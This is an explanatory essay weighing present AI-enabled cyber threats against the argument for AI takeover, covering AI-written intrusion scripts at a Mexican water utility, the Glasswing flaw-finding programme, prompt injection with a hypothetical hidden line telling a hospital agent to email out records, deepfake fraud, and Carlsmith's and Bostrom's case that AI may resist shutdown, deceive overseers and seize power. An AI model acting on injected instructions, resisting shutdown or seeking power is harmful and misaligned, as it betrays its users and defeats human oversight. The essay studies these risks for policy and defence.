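A case in Mexico shows this more clearly, because investigators recovered the attacker's files. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, describes how an unknown attacker got into the office network of a Monterrey-area water utility in January 2026. Dragos studied more than 350 files from the wider campaign, most of them scripts written by AI. Claude had written one 17,000-line program for working inside the victims' networks and kept improving it as parts failed.

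The attacker knew little about water systems and had shown no interest in the utility's industrial equipment. But while exploring the network, Claude found a server that connected the offices to the industrial side, identified it as important and looked for a way in. It read the manufacturer's documentation, listed likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker reached the equipment that handles the water.

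Dragos concluded that public discussion had exaggerated AI's ability to disrupt infrastructure by itself. It had not observed attackers with that capability, and found that the models contributed no new techniques specific to industrial systems. It also advised utilities to add the kind of network monitoring it sells to their preventive defences, but that commercial interest doesn't explain why it would play down the threat.

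### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

Attackers can also use AI to find weaknesses nobody knew about. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it take different skills. A researcher might notice that a program mishandles very long file names, then need weeks to develop an exploit, a working method of taking over the computer. The program's maintainers have to confirm the flaw, write a patch and persuade people to install it. Publishing the patch reveals the flaw to attackers, who can compare the old code with the new. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such public clues into exploits, leaving users less time to update.

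On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Instead it launched Project Glasswing, which gave companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Cisco access so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

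Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured how well models build exploits. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. This is good evidence of a real jump, although some of the tests were easier than attacking a well-run system. ExploitGym, for example, switches off standard security protections.

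In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. But the institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the technology site Digit.

The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and companies that search much harder will find more flaws with almost any capable tool. The startup AISLE said some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview.

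The model found much less in curl, a data transfer program that several AI scanners had already checked. It reported one minor vulnerability and four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found more advanced kinds of problems than earlier tools had. This suggests that older models could have found some of the flaws it found elsewhere, though one heavily checked program isn't enough to be sure. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, which would still save people a great deal of time.

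Software maintainers lacked the time to fix the flaws being found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after about six weeks, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

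By November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The record had grown by nearly 12,000 findings since September but by only 15 fixes. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) brought criticism of the low number of fixes to a wider security audience.

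The 217 fixes understate what the project achieved. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that the public record covers only open-source software, so it leaves out anything that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco repaired in their own products. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. The total of 37,966 may also be the wrong number to compare with the fixes. In May, Anthropic had not yet reported most of the findings to anyone, so maintainers could not have fixed them.

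The speed of repair seems to depend heavily on who owns the code. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was generally available, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed this largely to the companies fixing their own software, while open-source repairs have to go through volunteers. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, stopped all its security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026 to give its tired volunteers a rest. Gascón (2026) wrote in *Newsletter #017* that no emergency occurred during the break and that the foundation still published a record 34 vulnerabilities that month.

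Attackers have not clearly benefited from the backlog yet. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of only two that had been exploited in real attacks. Only one case of misuse that Anthropic described in September involved its Mythos-class models, and it was a case of copying a model's abilities. But Glasswing was meant to repair software before attackers had comparable tools, so the low number of attacks so far is weak evidence of what will happen to the remaining flaws.

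### Agents that have too much access

In the cases above, attackers used AI systems against their victims. An outsider can also harm an organisation through the organisation's own AI agent, most directly by prompt injection.

The hidden instructions can work because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the document it has been asked to read as one long sequence of text. Developers label the parts and train the model to obey some and treat the rest as information. But the labels are also text, and following them is learned behavior that can fail. Programmers once had a similar problem with databases, where a visitor could type a command into a box meant for a name. They solved it by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no such separation inside them, although developers can build some of it into the surrounding software.

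Suppose someone hides a line in the hospital's intake form instructing the agent to email the last hundred records to an outside address. This could cause a serious breach if the agent can open every record and send email, but if it can only read that form and draft a reply, the worst likely result is a strange draft. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft, even if the model follows the hidden instruction.

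Researchers have shown that the attack works on commercial products. In 2025 Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, leak information from the files it could read, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. Criminals also use the attack. Anthropic lists prompt injection against agent software such as OpenClaw among the techniques of opportunistic hackers.

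Attackers don't always need to hide their instructions. The Chinese group told Claude a false story about who they were, and an unsupported claim of approval worked on models in Lee and colleagues' hospital tests. A model usually can't check such claims. A new employee might also believe them, but could phone a manager and would probably hesitate before copying a thousand files.

Organisations give agents broad permissions because an agent that has to ask before every step saves little work, and because letting it use an employee's account is simpler than deciding which of that employee's hundreds of permissions it needs. The agent then has access that the employee may never have used. Stolen keys add to the problem. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, intruders took a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

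There is less public evidence of actual losses from prompt injection than from ordinary intrusions. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from researchers' demonstrations, which show that an attack is possible but not how often attacks happen. Practitioners still have good reason to limit an agent's access, since doing so takes little effort and also limits the damage from honest mistakes.

### Impersonation and fraud

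Fraud often depends on convincing someone who can move money that a request comes from a person they trust. AI makes this easier. It can write a fluent letter in the victim's language, copy a voice from a short recording, or put a familiar face on a video call. In 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated fakes of senior colleagues.

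The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024. About $2.8 billion was from business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a business email account to redirect payments. The figures do not show how much of this money criminals stole with the help of AI, and email fraud already caused large losses before chatbots existed.

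Individual cases can be just as hard to classify. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls, but it did not say whether the criminal had used AI. The role of AI is clearer in the September misuse report because its cases involve people who used Claude, including the operators of a network of fake dating apps.

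The best defences work even when nobody recognises the fake. A company can require staff to confirm a payment by calling a number they already have, or require a second person to approve every large transfer, and both rules work as well against a cloned voice as against a human impersonator.

### The ransomware paper

Practitioners who doubt predictions of takeover can be just as critical of exaggerated claims about the present. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security, examined about 2,800 ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment to release it. According to the paper, AI had driven about 80% of the attacks.

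The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. The paper also included Emotet, malware that had been inactive for years. Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, ridiculed the paper too, and MIT withdrew it.

The critics objected to the number, which could be wrong even if ransomware groups did use AI. Anthropic has since documented extortionists who rely heavily on AI. A security manager who believed the number might have spent the year's budget on products that promise to detect AI-written malware, when attackers still usually got into companies through stolen passwords and unpatched software. Safe Security, like most companies that publish figures on AI attacks, also sells protection against attacks.

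The curl maintainer, Dragos and VulnCheck each responded to large claims by checking the logs, files or list of patches, and reported finding less than the headlines had suggested. People who judge claims this way will be hard to persuade of the risk of an AI takeover, because nobody can produce logs of one.

### A known source, observed cases and available defences

For all of these threats, a security team can say who or what would cause the harm, usually a spy, a criminal or a carelessly granted permission. The summer 2026 incidents in which AI models broke out of tests had no attacker behind them and fit this description less well.

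Practitioners can also point to past cases, even where they disagree about how many there are or how much AI contributed. These cases let them estimate likelihood as the NIST guide recommends. For example, a utility that runs an exposed controller can tell without a theory of machine intelligence that strangers may tamper with it, because strangers tampered with such controllers in at least seven states within a few days.

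Defences against these threats already exist. In the August advisory, the NSA and its partners told operators to take controllers off the internet, install patches, strengthen passwords and watch for unusual activity. Almost none of this advice is specific to AI. Anthropic gave similar advice about Mythos-class models and conceded that it was not new. Prompt injection is a partial exception because it has no complete remedy, but an organisation can still limit what its agents can access.

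Not everyone can afford the available defences or is required to adopt them. Under President Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic cybersecurity at water utilities. Sabin reports that it withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a hack briefly took the plant in Braham, Minnesota, offline, and that the town's mayor complained about states ordering security upgrades without paying for them.

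## The argument for putting takeover first

People who put takeover first need not deny any of the attacks described so far. They argue that a later and less certain event deserves more planning because nobody could recover from it. Several writers have developed the argument since the late 2000s. Its strongest version runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers will soon build AI systems that plan better than people do.
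2. Training may give some of these systems aims that their developers did not intend.
3. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would help with almost any aim, so a system with unintended aims would have reason to do both.
4. Such systems could overcome human defences.
5. People would not regain control afterwards.
6. This threat should therefore organise our planning, even if its probability is modest.

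### Planning ability and unintended aims

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave one of the fullest accounts of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He defined the systems that worried him by three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans using a model of the world; and that model is accurate enough to show what they would gain from power over people. A chess program doesn't meet this definition, however well it plays, because it has no model of the company that runs it.

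He saw no reason for human ability to be the upper limit. A brain has to fit inside a skull, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock ticks about two billion times a second. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from MIRI, the research institute where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, adds that AI could outstrip people through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical skill. A sceptic who rules out one still has to deal with the others. These are good reasons to think that machines can surpass people at planning, but the claim that they will do so soon rests on separate evidence about the pace of AI progress.

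Unintended aims could come from the way developers train AI. Developers adjust a modern system until it scores well on some measure of its behaviour, rather than writing its aims into its code. As Carlsmith points out, they neither directly control nor understand the objectives that result. Suppose a developer trained the hospital's agent on the ratings doctors gave its letters. The agent might end up aiming to write accurate letters, or aiming to write letters doctors like. The ratings would not distinguish between the two until doctors began to catch errors in letters they had liked. In a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a worse possibility, in which training favours systems that seek influence because scoring well is a good way for them to get it.

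The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a system could be very intelligent and care only about calculating the digits of pi. If he is right, we can't assume that a very intelligent system would notice that its goal was foolish and drop it. The thesis concerns only what is possible. How often training would produce such a system is a question for experiments, including those in which models game their scores.

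### Instrumental convergence

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave a reason to think that an AI with an odd aim could be dangerous. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) illustrates the idea with a robot that cares only about playing chess. If somebody turns the robot off, it will play no more games, so it has a reason to stop them. If somebody changes its goal, its future self will play less chess, so it has a reason to protect the goal too. More computing power would improve its play. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot could use money to buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

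Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals make a wide range of final goals more likely to be achieved in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present final goals, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, and nobody says they have a drive to do it. Similarly, a machine could resist shutdown because being shut down would interfere with its goals, even if it had no fear of death.

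Giving a system a modest goal might not solve the problem. Bostrom imagined an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still use extra resources to check the count again and again, because each check would make it slightly more certain. It would stop only if checking had some drawback or it had something better to do.

Bostrom also accepted that an agent might not find more resources worth the effort if it lacked the technology to use them, or if rivals of similar strength had already taken them. The argument that agents will try to survive also assumes that their goals extend into the future. A hospital agent whose only goal was to finish today's letters would have little use for a second data centre, but one that aimed to keep waiting times low for the next ten years might want one. Companies that want agents to run long projects therefore have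 a commercial reason to build the kind the thesis fits best.

An AI system could also have a reason to seek power and still not seek it. If it valued obedience, or expected its overseers to catch it, it could have a stronger reason to leave the off switch alone. Omohundro's definition allows for this, since developers may be able to counteract a drive. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate claims. This is useful because someone could accept that AI systems will often have unintended goals and still doubt that many would seek power to achieve them.

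### Overcoming defences for good

Most technical disasters are passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but, as Carlsmith observes, it isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking AI system, like a hacker, would work against the people trying to contain it.

Carlsmith describes several ways such a system could gain power. It could pay, deceive or threaten people. It could lobby governments, weaken the institutions that might respond, or coordinate with copies of itself better than human groups do. It could also develop weapons. Much of its power might come from peaceful trade. He notes that some of this would be slow, since certain kinds of science need laboratories, workers and physical experiments.

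Nate Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that a sufficiently capable system would have a much easier time taking over, because the main obstacle to overwhelming power is the quality of a system's thinking. Soares says that with an internet connection, it could obtain money anonymously and hire people to do laboratory work without meeting them. It might then build a swarm of tiny machines that spread unnoticed into everybody's bloodstream and kill everyone at once. Carlsmith replied that stories of total victory get harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology or almost unlimited hacking ability. Soares's estimate depends heavily on the assumption that thought alone can replace years of failed experiments, which nobody has tested.

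The loss would be permanent only if people also failed to correct it later. Carlsmith suggests that an AI system might make so many copies of itself that people could remove them only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. It might control weapons that made fighting it too dangerous. Or it might behave well for a long time after its release and seek power only when the chance of success justified the risk of detection. People might then agree to share power with it, but he doubts the arrangement would be stable, since a system with long-term aims would still have reasons to seek more.

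He does not treat permanence as certain. He can imagine AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, with people containing each failure and tightening the rules afterwards.

### From a modest probability to a priority

Even a high probability of takeover would not show that takeover should come first. Carlsmith says he is not assessing which measures could lower the risk or comparing it with other problems. Those who give takeover priority usually argue from the size of the loss. A 5% chance of an event that killed all 8 billion people would have the same expected death toll as the certain deaths of 400 million. Takeover need not kill everyone, so this calculation overstates the immediate loss. But it also leaves out the lives and achievements of later generations, which many of these writers care about most.

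*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence may be. The paper argues that an infinite loss makes any probability above zero look decisive and so ends the debate. This is a good objection to anyone who relies on an infinite loss and a tiny probability, but it has less force against an estimate of one in twenty, since people insure themselves against much less likely events. Richards and colleagues have a better point when they say that governments and researchers have limited money and attention, because the size of a possible loss doesn't show that spending on it would do any good.

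### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about what would happen by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true. "APS" is his abbreviation for systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

| Premise, with Carlsmith's wording in quotation marks | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
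|---|---|---|
| "It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems" | 65% | 65% |
| "There will be strong incentives to build APS systems" | 80% | 52% |
| It will be "much harder" to develop APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but are "superficially attractive to deploy anyway" | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems will "seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways", causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
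| This will scale "to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" | 40% | 5.4% |
| "This will constitute an existential catastrophe" | 95% | 5.1% |

He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. He gave the last premise a 95% probability because he thought losing power by accident would very probably have this effect, though he had not considered the question at length. He did not claim that humans have a right to rule over AI for ever, and thought people might one day rightly choose to share power.

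The two 40% figures reduce the result most. On alignment, he expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any conditions, but he was much less sure this was true of a system that only had to behave acceptably in the conditions it would actually meet. Developers might get a long way by penalising power-seeking whenever they saw it in training, and ordinary tests would reveal many of the remaining problems. On disempowerment, he noted that $1 trillion in damage is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the defeat of humanity.

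Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that did not fit every premise. In a note added in May 2022, he said his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he did not give new figures for the separate premises. He may have raised the figure for disempowerment, since he told Soares he had been thinking of doing so. He reasoned that in a world where AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, they might well go on to do worse.

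The result is very sensitive to such revisions. Doubling both 40% figures to 80% would raise the product to about 21%, and halving them to 20% would lower it to 1.3%, so two people who agreed on the other four premises could still differ by a factor of sixteen. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, his answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

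Events can also change the inputs. Someone who thinks progress since 2021 has proved that developers are able to build APS systems, and that they want to, would now set both premises to 100%. With Carlsmith's other numbers unchanged, the result would be about 10%.

### The dispute over multiplying premises

Critics of the takeover argument say that a scenario requiring many uncertain steps should have a low probability. Six steps with a 50% chance each, for example, have a joint probability of about 1.6%. Richards and colleagues argue that there are further steps. Before AI could do without people, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and each of these would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. Carlsmith shared some of this doubt. His own scenario struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that scenarios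 like it are usually wrong.

Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that this method can make almost anything look unlikely. He cites an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump had cleared four of them, the same figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%. Whatever had got Trump past the earlier hurdles was also likely to help him with the later ones.

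Yudkowsky thinks that people who estimate an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages rarely adjust the later ones enough when they only imagine the earlier stages succeeding. They also avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so every extra stage lowers the estimate, and they forget that the outcome may be reachable by a route that skips some stages.

The worry about imagined successes applies to AI. If misaligned systems had caused a trillion dollars of damage, then training, testing and early warnings would all have failed. Someone in that world should be more pessimistic about the chance of further failure than someone today. Carlsmith later described a related pattern: people who had not been worried about AI become much more worried after they try a new model. This makes sense if the model or some other evidence surprised them, but if they had expected the improvement,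 they should have been worried already.

Soares suspects that Carlsmith's 5% owes a lot to the multi-step format. He points out that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain about each step will end up near 1.5% with six steps and 12.5% with three, and 5% falls between the two. He also applies the method to survival instead of disaster, using figures meant purely as an illustration. If survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture, then probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would give humanity only a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if not all three conditions hold. Yudkowsky makes the same objection to chains of steps leading to disaster.

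In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland raises a similar concern about framing. He thinks risk estimates are too low when people ask how the world might avoid a catastrophe, and would prefer them to ask how it might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

Counting routes can mislead people as easily as counting steps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that someone who lists many ways something could happen, and slightly overestimates the probability of each, will get a total that is much too high. Ten independent routes to disaster at 10% each give a 65% chance of disaster, even though 10% may have seemed cautious for each. Carlsmith conceded that his premises left out some routes, such as a system that escapes before anyone decides to release it, but he doubted that these accounted for as much as half of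 the risk.

He also defended breaking arguments into steps, because some predictions require several things to happen. His example was the prediction that a lottery winner will soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone who judged that as a single event might overlook how many things have to happen. One reader who replied to Yudkowsky had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, and recalled that its best forecasters broke questions down this way all the time.

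Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, so any error must come from the numbers used or from routes to takeover that the argument omits. Carlsmith and Soares both tried a shorter version with three premises, so readers can see how much the number of steps matters.

| Premise in the short version | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
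| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed misaligned systems disempower people on a catastrophic scale | 20% | 95% |
| Product | About 5% | About 77% |

With six premises, Carlsmith had also got about 5%, and Soares got about 69%. Changing the number of premises therefore moved Soares's answer by eight percentage points and Carlsmith's hardly at all, while the two were about seventy points apart. This is a rough test, since both already knew the longer version and Soares chose his figures quickly, but it suggests that their disagreement comes much more from their beliefs about AI than from the method. They differ most on disempowerment, where Soares's figure is almost five times Carlsmith's. His figure is almost three times as high on alignment and about 1.3 times as high on feasibility.

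### The premises that practitioners contest

Security practitioners mainly dispute the premises about capability, intent, and the failure of defences and recovery. They have less reason to dispute that companies want powerful agents, since many practitioners are already being asked to secure such agents, or that a permanent loss of human power would be a disaster.

A security practitioner can expect human-level AI soon, as most of the national security respondents did, and still ask whether better planning would give an AI system power over guarded networks and physical equipment. Practitioners are also used to adversaries who want money or secrets, and many expect AI systems to malfunction or obey criminals rather than pursue their own aims.

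Defences and recovery may matter most, since the national security respondents thought loss of control was far more likely than extinction. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's other figures but thought people would stop misaligned systems from permanently disempowering humanity in 96% of cases, rather than 60%, would put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 0.5%.

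## How capable AI is and how fast it is improving

The takeover argument starts from the premise that developers will soon build AI systems that plan better than people. No test measures that ability directly, so many people who expect such systems within a few years rely on the nearest substitute, the length of the tasks an AI agent can finish by itself.

### The length of task an agent can finish

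*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, called a time horizon. The researchers, at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and worked out the task length at which each model would succeed half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

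Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest time horizon METR had measured at the start of 2026 was about five hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had earlier estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

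At the new pace, the horizon would double 3.3 times in a year, growing about tenfold. It would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027. At the older pace, it would reach about 89 hours, or a little over two working weeks.

The trend is more certain than the 27-hour estimate for November. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put the November figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, an error that large would shift the date at which models reach any given length by only about four months. The reanalysis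 couldn't rule out that METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would be more serious because the doubling time itself could then be wrong.

Some tenfold increases in the length of tasks AI can complete are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The step from 27 hours to 270 could be harder or easier than either. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing scale of AI capability has equal steps, so whether AI is improving "exponentially" depends as much on the scale chosen as on AI itself.

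It is also unclear what 270 hours would be enough for. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. Its members expect rapid progress, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they don't know what horizon a model would need before a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In the spring, Daniel Kokotajlo had lowered his own guess from three years to one because a new model impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

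### Messy and contested work

METR measures time horizons on tasks that a computer can grade, which are also the easiest tasks for developers to train models on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when software can check each attempt immediately, for example by testing whether a program runs. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on other kinds of work might not have sped up as much.

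METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. It asked them to design new AI tests for its researchers, and the staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for every model a year earlier. METR still has too few tasks of this kind to estimate how quickly models are improving at them.

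Models are just as uneven in ordinary jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real work from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for employees. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured agents inside the company's research teams. Without human help, they finished 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A model with a 27-hour horizon should complete well over half of tasks that take two to four hours, so OpenAI's agents did much worse on the company's work than METR's tests would suggest.

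The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks the gap discredits the forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of tasks that agents could complete with 80% success. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Projections based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections implied.

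The direction of this result is believable, but its size is doubtful. Naam estimated the models' METR horizons from their scores on a different index. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If one task in six were impossible, an agent would have to complete 96% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if one in four were impossible, it could score at most 75%.

A takeover attempt would resemble OpenAI's messy work more than METR's tests, and people would be trying to stop it. The hospital's agent might rebuild the appointment database, a week's work for an engineer, and still fail to win over a head nurse who distrusts it. Unreliability would also hamper some plans more than others. An intruder who fails at nineteen water utilities and gets into the twentieth has succeeded, but a plan that needs ten steps to work, each with an 80% chance, would succeed only about once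 in nine attempts, and any failure might alert somebody. An agent would do better if it noticed and fixed its own mistakes, as Claude did in the Monterrey intrusion when it kept rewriting a program that failed. Still, long time horizons are better evidence that AI will help hackers than that it could carry out a takeover.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The main reason to expect short timelines is that AI may help improve AI. Better models would speed up AI research, which would produce still better models, in a loop called recursive self-improvement. If this is already under way, future progress could be faster than in the past, and today's weaknesses might not last long.

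Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. In an earlier internal test, Claude had to choose the next step in a research session. Its score compared with a human researcher's rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

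The share of work that AI leads is different from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A larger gain would have to come from Claude's help with the other 74%, or from research that nobody would otherwise have done. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled its research speed.

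METR then spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, based on a combined score from tests that mostly had checkable answers. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were. METR guessed that about 80% of the extra speed came from AI by October 2026. On those figures, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

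Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that the public data fitted quite well with a single jump when Anthropic built its Mythos models, followed by progress at about 1.6 times the earlier rate. That would still be an acceleration, but part of the rise would have been a one-off.

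Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although AI had automated some parts of the work. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026).

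Both statements could be true. AI might do a lot of useful work while overall progress stays on trend, if the remaining problems are getting harder or researchers are waiting for computing power. Google also released four models in five weeks, but a faster schedule doesn't mean each model was a bigger advance. The safety report is better evidence because Google based it on measurements of its whole research process, but it came out before most of those releases.

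OpenAI's account falls in between. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to 龙, in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked by mid-August, but high-level planning was only a small share of their output. Running time is a poor measure of progress because an agent can spend a whole night on a bad idea.

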